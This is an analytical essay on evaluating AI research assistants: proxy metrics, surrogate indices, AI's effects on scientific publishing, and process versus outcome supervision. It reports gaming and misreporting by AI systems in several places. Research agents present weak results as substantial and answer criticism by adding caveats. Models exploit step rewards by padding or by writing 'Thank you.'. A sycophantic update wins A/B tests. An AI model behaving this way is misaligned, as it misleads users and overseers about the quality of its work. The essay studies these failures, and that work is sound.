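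| Clicks on the evidence behind a report's citations rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries | They had learned to check claims | They had found errors and trusted Asta less |
| Clicks from the paper finder's lists to papers fell by 24% over the same period | The list told them enough | They had stopped reading papers |
| 53% of new users returned after a successful first query, and 10% after an error | Asta had helped them | Asta had seemed to help them |

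Haddad and colleagues prefer the favourable reading of both click trends. But clicks through to papers are their main measure of success, so they are interpreting a fall in that measure as a sign that the paper finder works well. They may be right, but a team with a target for clicks would have seen the same fall as a failure. Asta's makers could test whether clicks on evidence reflect diligence or distrust by looking at which claims users check. Diligent users would probably check the claims that matter most to their work, while distrustful users would probably check the claims that look wrong.

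The share of the report-writing tool's users who left for good stayed close to 11% for all response times under five minutes. If an experiment confirms this, a company could give its tool more time to check sources without losing more users.

To test whether clicks measure success, the researchers had a language model judge the quality of about 10,000 reports. Users clicked through to papers from 5.5% of the reports it rated highly and 3.9% of the others, and the return rates were 62.3% and 54.7%, respectively. With so many reports, these differences are statistically clear, but judged quality correlates only weakly with clicks (0.026) and returns (0.052). Clicks are therefore almost no help in judging the quality of an individual report.

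The judge may not be a good standard either. Its verdicts matched users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 73.9% of 138 reports, but approving every report would have matched 72.5%. It approved 22 of the 38 reports that users marked down.

### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

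Users had to search again to find what they wanted. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant in comparison with the ordinary results. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't help to compare versions in an A/B test, because the company decides how many users see each one. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that users are struggling, while fewer may mean that they have given up. The researchers therefore preferred sessions per user, since satisfied users come back more often.

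Suppose users normally have ten sessions a month with two queries each. If worse results lead to nine sessions with 2.5 queries each, monthly queries per user rise from 20 to 22.5, even though users visit 10% less often. Sessions per user would reveal the problem, but perhaps only after some time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) quotes research that found that when Bing later made its results worse on purpose, users "gradually lost confidence" and came back less often.

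Return visits are a less suitable measure of value for research assistants than for search engines. Bing's users could see that their results were poor, but a reader of the microplastics report won't stay away because it omits a study she has never heard of.

### Predicting a later outcome from early measures

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem, because a cancer trial can measure tumours much sooner than it can measure survival. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for deciding when an early measurement can stand in for a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

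W ⊥ Y | S, X

where W is the treatment, Y the later outcome, S the surrogate, and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The formula means that once S and X are known, W provides no further information about Y.

For a research assistant, W could be the version of the tool, S the user's rating, and Y the value of her conclusion three months later. The rating can stand in for that value only if similar users who give the same rating reach equally good conclusions with both versions. The rating fails this test if the new version gets the same rating for a tidier report with weaker evidence. A company can check this only if it records the version, the rating and the later outcome for the same users.

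A single measure rarely captures everything a change does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. They first use older data, in which both the early measures and the later outcome are known, to estimate

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average later outcome for people with early measurements s and characteristics x. In the new experiment, they calculate the index for every participant. With random assignment, the estimate is simply

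long-term effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

In a linear model, this amounts to multiplying the change's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the older data, then adding the results. The method needs three assumptions:

- unconfoundedness, meaning that nothing except the treatment makes the groups differ systematically, which random assignment ensures;
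- surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early measures together;
- comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the older data and in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in Riverside, California, that raised participants' employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect averaged 11.7 points in the first six quarters, so assuming that it would last would have greatly overestimated the nine-year average. The index predicted 6.1 points, based on employment, earnings and welfare payments from those six quarters and weights learned in three other parts of California.

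With only one quarter of data, however, the index predicted 1.1 points, and it took the nine-year results to show that six quarters were enough. Makers of research assistants would likewise have to measure later outcomes at least once before they could predict them. A new model might also make ratings impossible to compare with earlier ones, for example by writing so fluently that a high rating no longer means what it used to.

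### How a good proxy can predict the wrong sign

Suppose a company changes its tool to write more readable reports but do less checking. Ratings rise by 4 points. In the company's older data, each rating point goes with 0.5 units of research value, so the predicted effect is 0.5 × 4 = +2. But the reduced checking also lowers the value of users' conclusions by 3 units, and they don't notice. Even if the gain associated with higher ratings is real,

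true effect = 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The change improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes, yet it makes the outcome worse. Prentice's criterion fails here because, at any given rating, conclusions are worth 3 units less with the new version. If the loss from checking had been less than 2 units, the prediction would have been too high but still had the right sign.

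A second early measure could fix the prediction. Suppose the company also counts the claims the tool checks. If the change reduces that count by 6 and each check is worth 0.5 units, the index predicts 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is correct. But the company can learn what a check is worth only if the amount of checking varied in its older data.

The weight on ratings can also be wrong, because careful researchers might give higher ratings and reach better conclusions whichever tool they use. If only 0.2 of the 0.5 units is due to what made the report better, the same change brings a gain of 0.8, and a loss of 1 from reduced checking makes the total negative. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden common causes lead companies to overestimate long-term effects.

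Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs. Most considered this rare. The main exceptions were certain pricing experiments, attempts to make games more profitable, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. Facebook, for example, stopped using some signals of quality, including one against clickbait, when it ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

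Changing how a research assistant checks its sources changes content quality, so it falls under one of these exceptions. The general finding is also about business outcomes such as retention. A tool can keep its users for years while giving them false conclusions, in which case even the long-term metric would have the wrong sign. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B tests, and running them longer would have revealed the problem only if users had eventually tired of the update.

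*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares a surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of data with the effects measured after 63 days in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But among changes with a significant positive effect after 63 days, the index identified only 79% in one analysis and 65% in another. Overall agreement can be high despite such misses. If 10% of changes had a lasting benefit, an index that detected none of them could still be right 90% of the time.

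### Comparing effects across past experiments

A company with many completed A/B tests can also check whether changes that improved the proxy tended to improve the later outcome. It estimates each test's effects on both, then looks for a correlation between those effects across tests. This avoids some of the problems with comparing users, because each estimate comes from a randomised experiment.

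But the two estimates come from the same users and therefore share some of their errors. By chance, the group with the new version may contain more careful researchers, who give higher ratings and reach better conclusions. Both effects will then look too large. In another test the old version may get the careful researchers, and both will look too small. Across many tests, this produces a correlation even if none of the changes had any effect. In symbols,

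covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

Suppose the true effects on ratings and on research value each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, so changes that raise ratings tend to lower value. The errors in estimating these effects each have a variance of 3 and a covariance of +1.5. The estimated effects then have a variance of 4 and a covariance of +1. The true correlation is −0.5, but an analyst who correlates the estimates gets +0.25 and concludes that ratings are a useful proxy. Running more tests of the same size would make her more confident in this conclusion without correcting it.

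Larger tests help because they reduce estimation error. Alternatively, the analyst can randomly split the users in each test into two halves, then estimate the effect on ratings from one half and the effect on research value from the other. Both halves experience the same change, but the errors in the two estimates are independent.

However, removing shared errors can make it harder to choose between proxies. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies at the online retailer Zalando. In his worked example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8, while their error covariances are 1.0 and 0.4. Subtracting the error covariances recovers the true values but shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2. The random variation between experiments remains, so the analyst needs 16 times as many experiments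 to rank A above B with the same reliability.

This works only if better proxies also have larger shared errors, which was usually the case at Zalando. That might not be true of research assistants if the qualities that please users have little to do with sound conclusions. Provenzano's argument also concerns which proxy is best, not whether the best one is good enough. Even he avoids shared errors when he tests how well a proxy guides decisions. Using the same customers to make a decision and to evaluate it more than doubled the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method, from 0.249 to 0.562.

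The right proxy also depends on the size of the test. In a small test, the outcome may be too noisy to be useful, and a sensitive but imperfect proxy can lead to better decisions. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the outcome, with weights learned from past experiments.

None of these methods protects a proxy once teams start to target it directly. A participant in the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a company that finds a link between users' activity after 7 days and after 60 days. If a team then sends users a notification every 7 days, 7-day activity goes up for a reason that was absent from the earlier experiments.

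### Later outcomes that a research tool could record

The makers of research assistants could measure several outcomes closer to research value:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user's conclusion survives review after three months | A specialist checks it without knowing which version of the tool she used | Needs a lot of expert time |
| The report included the important studies | A librarian searches for what was available at the time | Doesn't detect poor reasoning |
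| The conclusion agrees with a later systematic review | The company waits for a review of the same question | Covers few questions, sometimes after years |
| The user's published paper keeps the report's claims | Software compares the two texts, with her permission | Authors can keep false claims |

The blind review comes closest to the goal. The company would randomly assign versions of the tool and ask users to write down their conclusion and how confident they were in it. Three months later, the specialist would judge whether the conclusion was sound given the evidence available at the time. The specialist would judge separately whether newer studies had overturned it, so that users aren't marked down for not considering evidence that didn't exist yet.

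Suppose 70% of conclusions survive with the old version, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of conclusions it needs for each version is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. That comes to about 290 per version, or 580 in total. If a review takes two hours and a specialist costs $100 an hour, the study costs about $116,000. To detect a rise to only 75%, the company would need about 2,500 conclusions in total and $500,000. Two hours is a guess, but the experts who ranked computer science reports for Hwang and colleagues spent 45 to 50 minutes on three reports without having to establish what was true.

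Reviewers' mistakes increase the number of conclusions the study needs. If reviewers misjudge 10% of sound conclusions and 10% of unsound ones, survival rates of 70% and 80% will look like 66% and 74%, and the study will need about 510 conclusions per version instead of 290. Users who never submit a conclusion are a more serious problem. If the new version leads more people with weak conclusions to drop out, it will look better than it is, so the company should also follow up with a random sample of those who didn't respond.

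A study of this size is too expensive to run for every A/B test, but a company could run one or two a year. The results would show whether its ratings and return rates still track research value, and could supply the older data for a surrogate index.

The evaluations that makers have published tend not to follow users' conclusions over time. In Elicit's study, 17 researchers graded finished reports and guessed how many hours the reports would save, and Haddad and colleagues compared clicks with return visits and a language model's verdicts, but neither study tracked what users went on to conclude. Outsiders can't do it with the Asta data because the public version omits user identifiers to protect privacy. The data does list the papers that each report cited, so specialists could check a sample of reports for missing studies and see whether users clicked less on the incomplete ones.

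## Output volume and quality in the scientific record

A tool's logs only record what a researcher does in the tool, whereas her papers are public and easy to count. Two large studies found that researchers who use AI publish many more papers, but it is much harder to establish whether those papers are any better.

One study is based on signs of AI in the writing, and the other on AI among a paper's research methods. Neither identifies users of AI research assistants, so both provide only indirect evidence about tools that search and summarise literature.

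### More preprints from authors who write with AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

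To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers took abstracts from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then compared how often each word occurred in the originals and in the rewritten versions. For each new abstract, they estimated the share of AI-modified sentences, α, that best explained its wording, using the formula

P(sentence) = (1 − α) × P(sentence if human) + α × P(sentence if AI)

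The researchers flagged an abstract as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged paper, and compared adopters' output with that of authors who never had a flagged paper. All the authors had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, so the results don't cover newcomers. The researchers also left out arXiv papers about AI itself, because that field was growing quickly anyway.

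The table shows how much adopters' monthly output rose relative to non-adopters'. Software inferred the authors' backgrounds from their names.

| Archive | All adopters | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | Asian names, institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 40.0% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 46.2% | 88.9% |

The 43.0% comes from the article's main text. The supplement gives 37.7% for the same group and reports 43.0% for all authors with East Asian names, wherever they work.

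In a simpler model, the overall gains were 0.83 extra papers a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN. Authors in the sample had averaged about two papers in 2022. The gains were largest for people who probably find it harder to write in English, which suggests that AI mainly saved them writing time. Faster writing is a real benefit, but it does not imply better reasoning.

The detector analyzes only abstracts, misses AI text that authors have edited heavily, and can't identify which co-author used AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between its scores and those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only 0.15 to 0.30 with a third method. In this design, even a detector that flagged papers at random would have shown a gain, whereas random errors normally make an effect look smaller because they mix up the groups.

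### How random flags can produce a gain

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, explain the problem. If an author posts n papers in a month and the detector flags each with probability p, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An author's first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The month before tends to be quiet, because the detector flagged none of the author's papers then, and the original study used that month as its baseline.

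Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with ordinary random variation, and the detector flags 20% of papers at random. The month of the first flag will contain 1.9 papers on average, and the month before it only 0.8. Output then returns to its average of 1, so the author appears to have become 25% more productive than in the month before the flag, although the author's underlying rate has not changed.

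Renault and colleagues rebuilt the analysis from arXiv data, then repeated it with flags unrelated to AI use. The table gives their average coefficients as percentages.

| What triggered a flag | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Chance | 35% |
| The AI detector, in years before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

They argue that this method would show a gain whether or not AI affected output. They don't claim that AI has no effect.

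Kusumegi and colleagues replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the distortion exists but argue it explains only part of the gain. Its size depends on how many papers are flagged, so they compared their detector, which had flagged 14.7% of papers, with random flagging at the same rate. Measured output was still about 13% higher with the detector's flags than with the random ones. They also argue that random flags exaggerate the distortion. Prolific authors are more likely both to be adopters and to be flagged at random, so the random comparison includes some of any real gain.

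Two other methods avoid the quiet baseline month. In the first, authors with a flagged paper in 2023 posted 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. This comparison has no control group, so the increase may include general growth in submissions. The second method added future adopters to the control group so that both groups had the same distortion, and the gain fell to about 7%. Neither method showed a gain in data from before ChatGPT.

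The new estimates range from about 7% to 25%, depending on the method and the detection threshold. Kusumegi and colleagues call the 7% a lower bound, but that holds only for the distortion that Renault and colleagues identified. Reverse causation could still account for some or all of the 7%. A researcher with three finished studies to write up has more reason to try an AI writing tool than a colleague with none, and would have posted more papers anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues state in their reply that none of their estimates is causal.

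### Complex writing and the quality of papers

More papers would be welcome if their quality held up. Kusumegi and colleagues approached this question through the writing itself, using a standard readability formula with its sign reversed:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −17, while one with 25 words per sentence and 2.2 syllables per word scores about 5.

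Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal occurred on all three archives and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. Promotional language followed the same pattern. The pattern was much less clear for sentence length, so vocabulary seems to account for most of the effect.

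This looks like the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Complex but clear prose used to take effort and knowledge to write, so a busy reviewer could treat it as a rough sign of careful work. A language model can now make the prose more sophisticated without changing the research behind it.

The measure of quality is a proxy, because it records only whether a preprint had reached a peer-reviewed outlet by June 2024. Papers posted that spring had little time to reach one, although the pattern held when the researchers compared papers from the same month and field. The matching also missed some publications. The researchers checked 50 apparently unpublished SSRN papers by hand and found that five had been published.

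A larger problem is that reviewers judge the prose along with the research. Some may dislike text that sounds like AI and reject a good study for its style. Complexity may also partly measure how much of a flagged abstract the AI wrote, in which case the result compares heavy and light use of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' data are consistent with their conclusion that complex AI prose often disguises weak science, but a firmer test would be to rewrite all the papers in the same style and then have experts assess the methods and results.

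### What adopters read and cite

The study also found, more favourably, that authors cited 11.9% more books after adopting AI. The works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations of their own. The increase in books was not statistically significant on SSRN. Renault and colleagues criticise only the output estimates, so their criticism doesn't directly undermine these citation findings.

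Kusumegi and colleagues also made a second comparison, which doesn't depend on detecting AI text. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Using arXiv's records of 246 million visits, they compared people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after that date. They included only users who had visited in both periods, so the result can't simply reflect new people trying Bing. Relative to Google users, Bing users opened 26.3% more books, and the typical paper they opened was about two months newer. The records don't distinguish chatbot answers from ordinary search results, so the effect of the chatbot alone may have been larger.

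These results are evidence against the fear that AI search would lead everyone to cite the same famous papers. But they measure the age, format and popularity of sources, not whether those sources support the claims they are cited for. An author who accepts a loosely relevant suggestion from a chatbot will also tend to cite something less famous than the standard reference. The data end before deep research tools came into use, so they can't show how those tools affect citations.

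### AI in the natural sciences since 1980

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify papers that use AI. Its F1 score against experts' labels was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

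Most of the AI in this study is not chatbots but other methods, commonly support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. A typical user is more like a geologist who trains a program to classify satellite images than a researcher who asks Elicit for a report. The researchers date the era of generative AI only from 2023 and describe their results for it as preliminary.

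Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, a well-funded laboratory with plenty of data can more easily use machine learning and can also publish more.

The way a study defines AI users can also create a gap in output between them and other scientists. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published at least one AI paper, and scientists who publish more have more chances to meet that definition. Suppose 90 scientists write 5 papers each and 10 scientists write 50 each, and every paper has a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper. AI users would be expected to average about 27 papers and the others about 8, a more than threefold difference, even though AI has no effect on anyone's output.

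Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the AI users still did better. This reduces the influence of early differences in talent and resources, but scientists who later publish more still have more chances to publish an AI paper. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the difference. A threefold gap between groups is therefore poor evidence that AI would triple any one scientist's output.

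### How to measure a range of topics

Hao and colleagues also report that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. They used SPECTER 2.0, a model that converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so each list works like a position on a map with 768 dimensions. In each discipline, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance to its farthest paper:

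knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper and the centre

Across 1,000 repeated samples, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. This measure depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across the map, pointed in the same direction. AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of subfields.

The article's abstract calls this a 4.63% reduction in the "collective volume of scientific topics", which is misleading. The figure is a difference in distance between two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science has lost 4.63% of its topics or that there has been a decline over time. For science as a whole to narrow, AI would have to draw researchers away from other subjects. Hao and colleagues think it does, because AI papers cluster in areas with plentiful data.

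Some difference would be likely even without such a shift, because AI papers share a vocabulary of methods that may place their abstracts closer together on the map. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

Researchers who build on AI papers also appear to interact less. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. However, the papers that built on a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that built on a given non-AI paper.

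Other studies that define AI and variety differently have reached mixed results. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, classified 227 million scholarly works and tried to separate those that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it. They also found that AI-based research concentrated on fewer topics. It received more citations than other research, but journals also retracted it more often, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields. Retractions are rare and depend partly on how closely people look for problems, but the higher retraction rate is another reason not to treat citations as a measure of quality.

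*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. In a sample of 1.1 million publications, almost 22% of AI papers ranked in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, compared with under 10% of other papers. But the other papers were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase. AI research could therefore cover a narrower area while connecting the ideas within it more originally.

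*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. It reports that language models at first widened the range of topics in medicine but later narrowed it, and that they caused a sharp rise in the share of papers in which every reported result was statistically significant. If researchers publish fewer null results, a research assistant will find less contrary evidence, however well it searches. But other influences on publishing may also have changed after ChatGPT's release, so the timing alone doesn't prove that language models were responsible.

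### Finished papers that did not answer the question

Publication records show what researchers produced with AI, but not how much of the research AI could do alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference reviewers would.

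For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Both agents completed all the engineering without human help and wrote a paper. Both succeeded by a count of finished papers, but the original authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches similar to the original authors'. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had selected or generated themselves, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half of their credit unspent, although their papers had not met their own standards. A plan that looks promising can easily fail in this way when carried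 out, much as AI-generated research ideas lost their lead over human ideas once people had executed them.

The agents also handled criticism badly. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, which identified many of the problems that the original authors later raised. The agents typically responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Caveats can make a report more honest without fixing an experiment that was too small to answer the question.

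Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all of the same failures occurred. The results are good evidence that AI research agents find it much easier to finish a paper than to answer its question, but they don't provide a reliable failure rate.

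They chose this method because they consider conference acceptance a weak test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success. An acceptance is much more informative when the developer discloses the failures. For example, an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for review at an ICLR workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

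Mathematics offers a stricter check for some results. If an author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer program can verify every step. A successful check establishes that the theorem, as stated in that language, follows from its axioms and definitions. But the formal statement may not match the claim in the paper. For example, a definition that accidentally excludes all the difficult cases could make a hard theorem trivial. The check also cannot show whether the result is new or important, or whether anyone understands why it is true.

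### Peer review with more papers and fewer signals

Rising output adds to the work of reviewers, who were already short of time. Kirgis and colleagues report that the growth in conference submissions has worsened the match between papers and qualified reviewers. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers need quick ways to tell which papers deserve close attention, and polished writing no longer helps them do this.

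Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely more on an author's reputation and institution. This would disadvantage researchers at less prestigious institutions, including many whom AI has helped to write in English. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by checking papers for inconsistent methods and unsupported claims.

Conferences have begun to experiment with AI tools for authors, such as Google's Paper Assistant Tool, and for reviewers, as in the NeurIPS trial of language models. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision and so might have filtered out both papers before a person had to read them. But the experiment doesn't show how many good papers the same reviewers would have rejected.

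If authors could run an automated check before submission, they could keep revising until their paper passed. Some would correct real errors, but others might do what the agents did and change only the wording. To find out which is more common, a conference could have specialists examine a random sample of the papers that passed, without telling them how many attempts each paper took.

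## Rewarding the steps of research and protecting the metrics

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, when AI reviewers criticised the agents' papers, the agents mostly added caveats without changing the research. A reviewer who judges only the finished text gives any author a reason to do this. Ought, the non-profit that Elicit grew out of, argued in 2022 that developers should judge the steps of the research instead.

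### Ought's argument

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes two ways to build an AI system. With outcome supervision, developers train or judge the whole system by its final result. With process supervision, they divide the task into steps a person can understand, and judge each step. Most real systems fall in between.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer process supervision. First, long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research rarely produce outcomes that developers could train on. Second, if developers train on a measurable proxy instead, a capable system will eventually find unintended ways to raise it.

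Its main example is a woman's literature review on whether iron supplements would help or harm her. She first settles what kind of iron she means and what benefits she hopes for. She then searches for papers and asks whether each study covers people like her, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards every study that fails a test and summarises the rest. If none remain, she relaxes the question and searches again. Ought calls this "far from a great process", but a specialist could check each of her answers without waiting to see how the supplements affect her health.

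Developers of a search engine could combine the two approaches. Supervising outcomes means adjusting the whole engine so that users rate its results highly. Supervising the process means breaking the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and building a component to answer each. As a compromise, developers could keep these components and use ratings only to decide how much weight each answer gets. Users' tastes would then affect how much expertise counts, but not whom the engine classifies as an expert.

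### Comparisons on mathematics problems

The early experiments used mathematics, where researchers can check both the steps and the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and a second to imitate solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems. But when the final answer was right, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution correctly gave 12 as the number of face masks a man needs, but one of its steps was that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

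The figures for wrong steps are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step, and 31.7% if one objection were enough. The two models also learned differently, one by practice and the other by imitation.

Outcome supervision did better when the researchers used it to train a reward model. They trained the reward model only on whether solutions reached the right answer, yet it agreed with human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time. The best language model trained against it made wrong steps in 3.4% of the problems it answered correctly, about the same as the 3.8% for a language model trained against a reward model that used step labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating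 users may raise their reported satisfaction.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 labels on individual steps. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities:

score = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × ...

When step scores are multiplied, a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%. A solution with nine steps at 99% and a tenth at 20% scores about 18%, so a single bad step is enough to make the overall score low.

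When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two models had different training data, but training on steps also did better in smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both methods.

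Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions. They deliberately didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable step scores remain when a model is trained to raise them.

### When step scores become the target

Later experiments did train models on step scores, and the models often learned to exploit them. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's step scores kept rising while the share of tasks it completed peaked and then fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models for whole answers. A language model in *Stop Summation* (2025) learned to write "Thank you." or nothing instead of solving the problem. The researchers solved this by adding a reward based on checking the model's answer against the correct one.

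*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that the way a model exploits step scores depends on how developers combine them. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the model wrote more and more steps. Under another scheme, it put everything into a single step.

Averaging step scores rewards padding because easy steps offset a bad one. A solution with three steps that score 90% and one that scores 20% averages 72.5%. Adding ten trivial steps at 99% would raise the average to 91% without correcting the mistake. Multiplying the scores prevents this, but each extra step then lowers the result, which gives the model a reason to show less of its work. A research assistant could similarly report dozens of trivial searches, or merge screening and synthesis into one step that nobody can check.

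*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formal condition for when step rewards are safe: every action that maximises the total step reward must also maximise the final outcome. One method that can meet it is potential-based shaping, in which developers reward changes in an estimate of progress:

step reward = progress after the step − progress before it

Over a whole project, these rewards add up to the final estimate minus the initial one. If all finished projects get the same final estimate, the agent gains nothing by taking a roundabout route, and only the separate outcome reward affects its choice. But this approach requires an outcome reward, and Ought recommended process supervision for tasks that lack one.

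According to *ARBOR* (2026), reinforcement learning for search agents relies "almost exclusively" on the correctness of the final answer, plus a penalty for bad formatting. Step rewards take a lot of compute because estimating the value of one search can mean returning to that point and running many more searches. But *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that outcome rewards give a decisive search and a redundant one the same credit.

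Newer methods combine the two approaches. In *OASES* (2026), a model answers the question from what it has found so far and earns rewards for searches that improve the answer. In its developers' tests, this method beat outcome-only training and earlier process methods on five benchmarks. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports an average lead of about five percentage points over two other process methods on seven sets of questions. On the set with the lowest scores, its method led the better of the two by only half a point.

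Both methods were tested on questions with known answers, and the *OASES* rewards depend on those answers. The results are good evidence that step rewards can help an agent learn which searches were useful, but much weaker evidence about contested research questions, where there is no answer key for scoring the steps.

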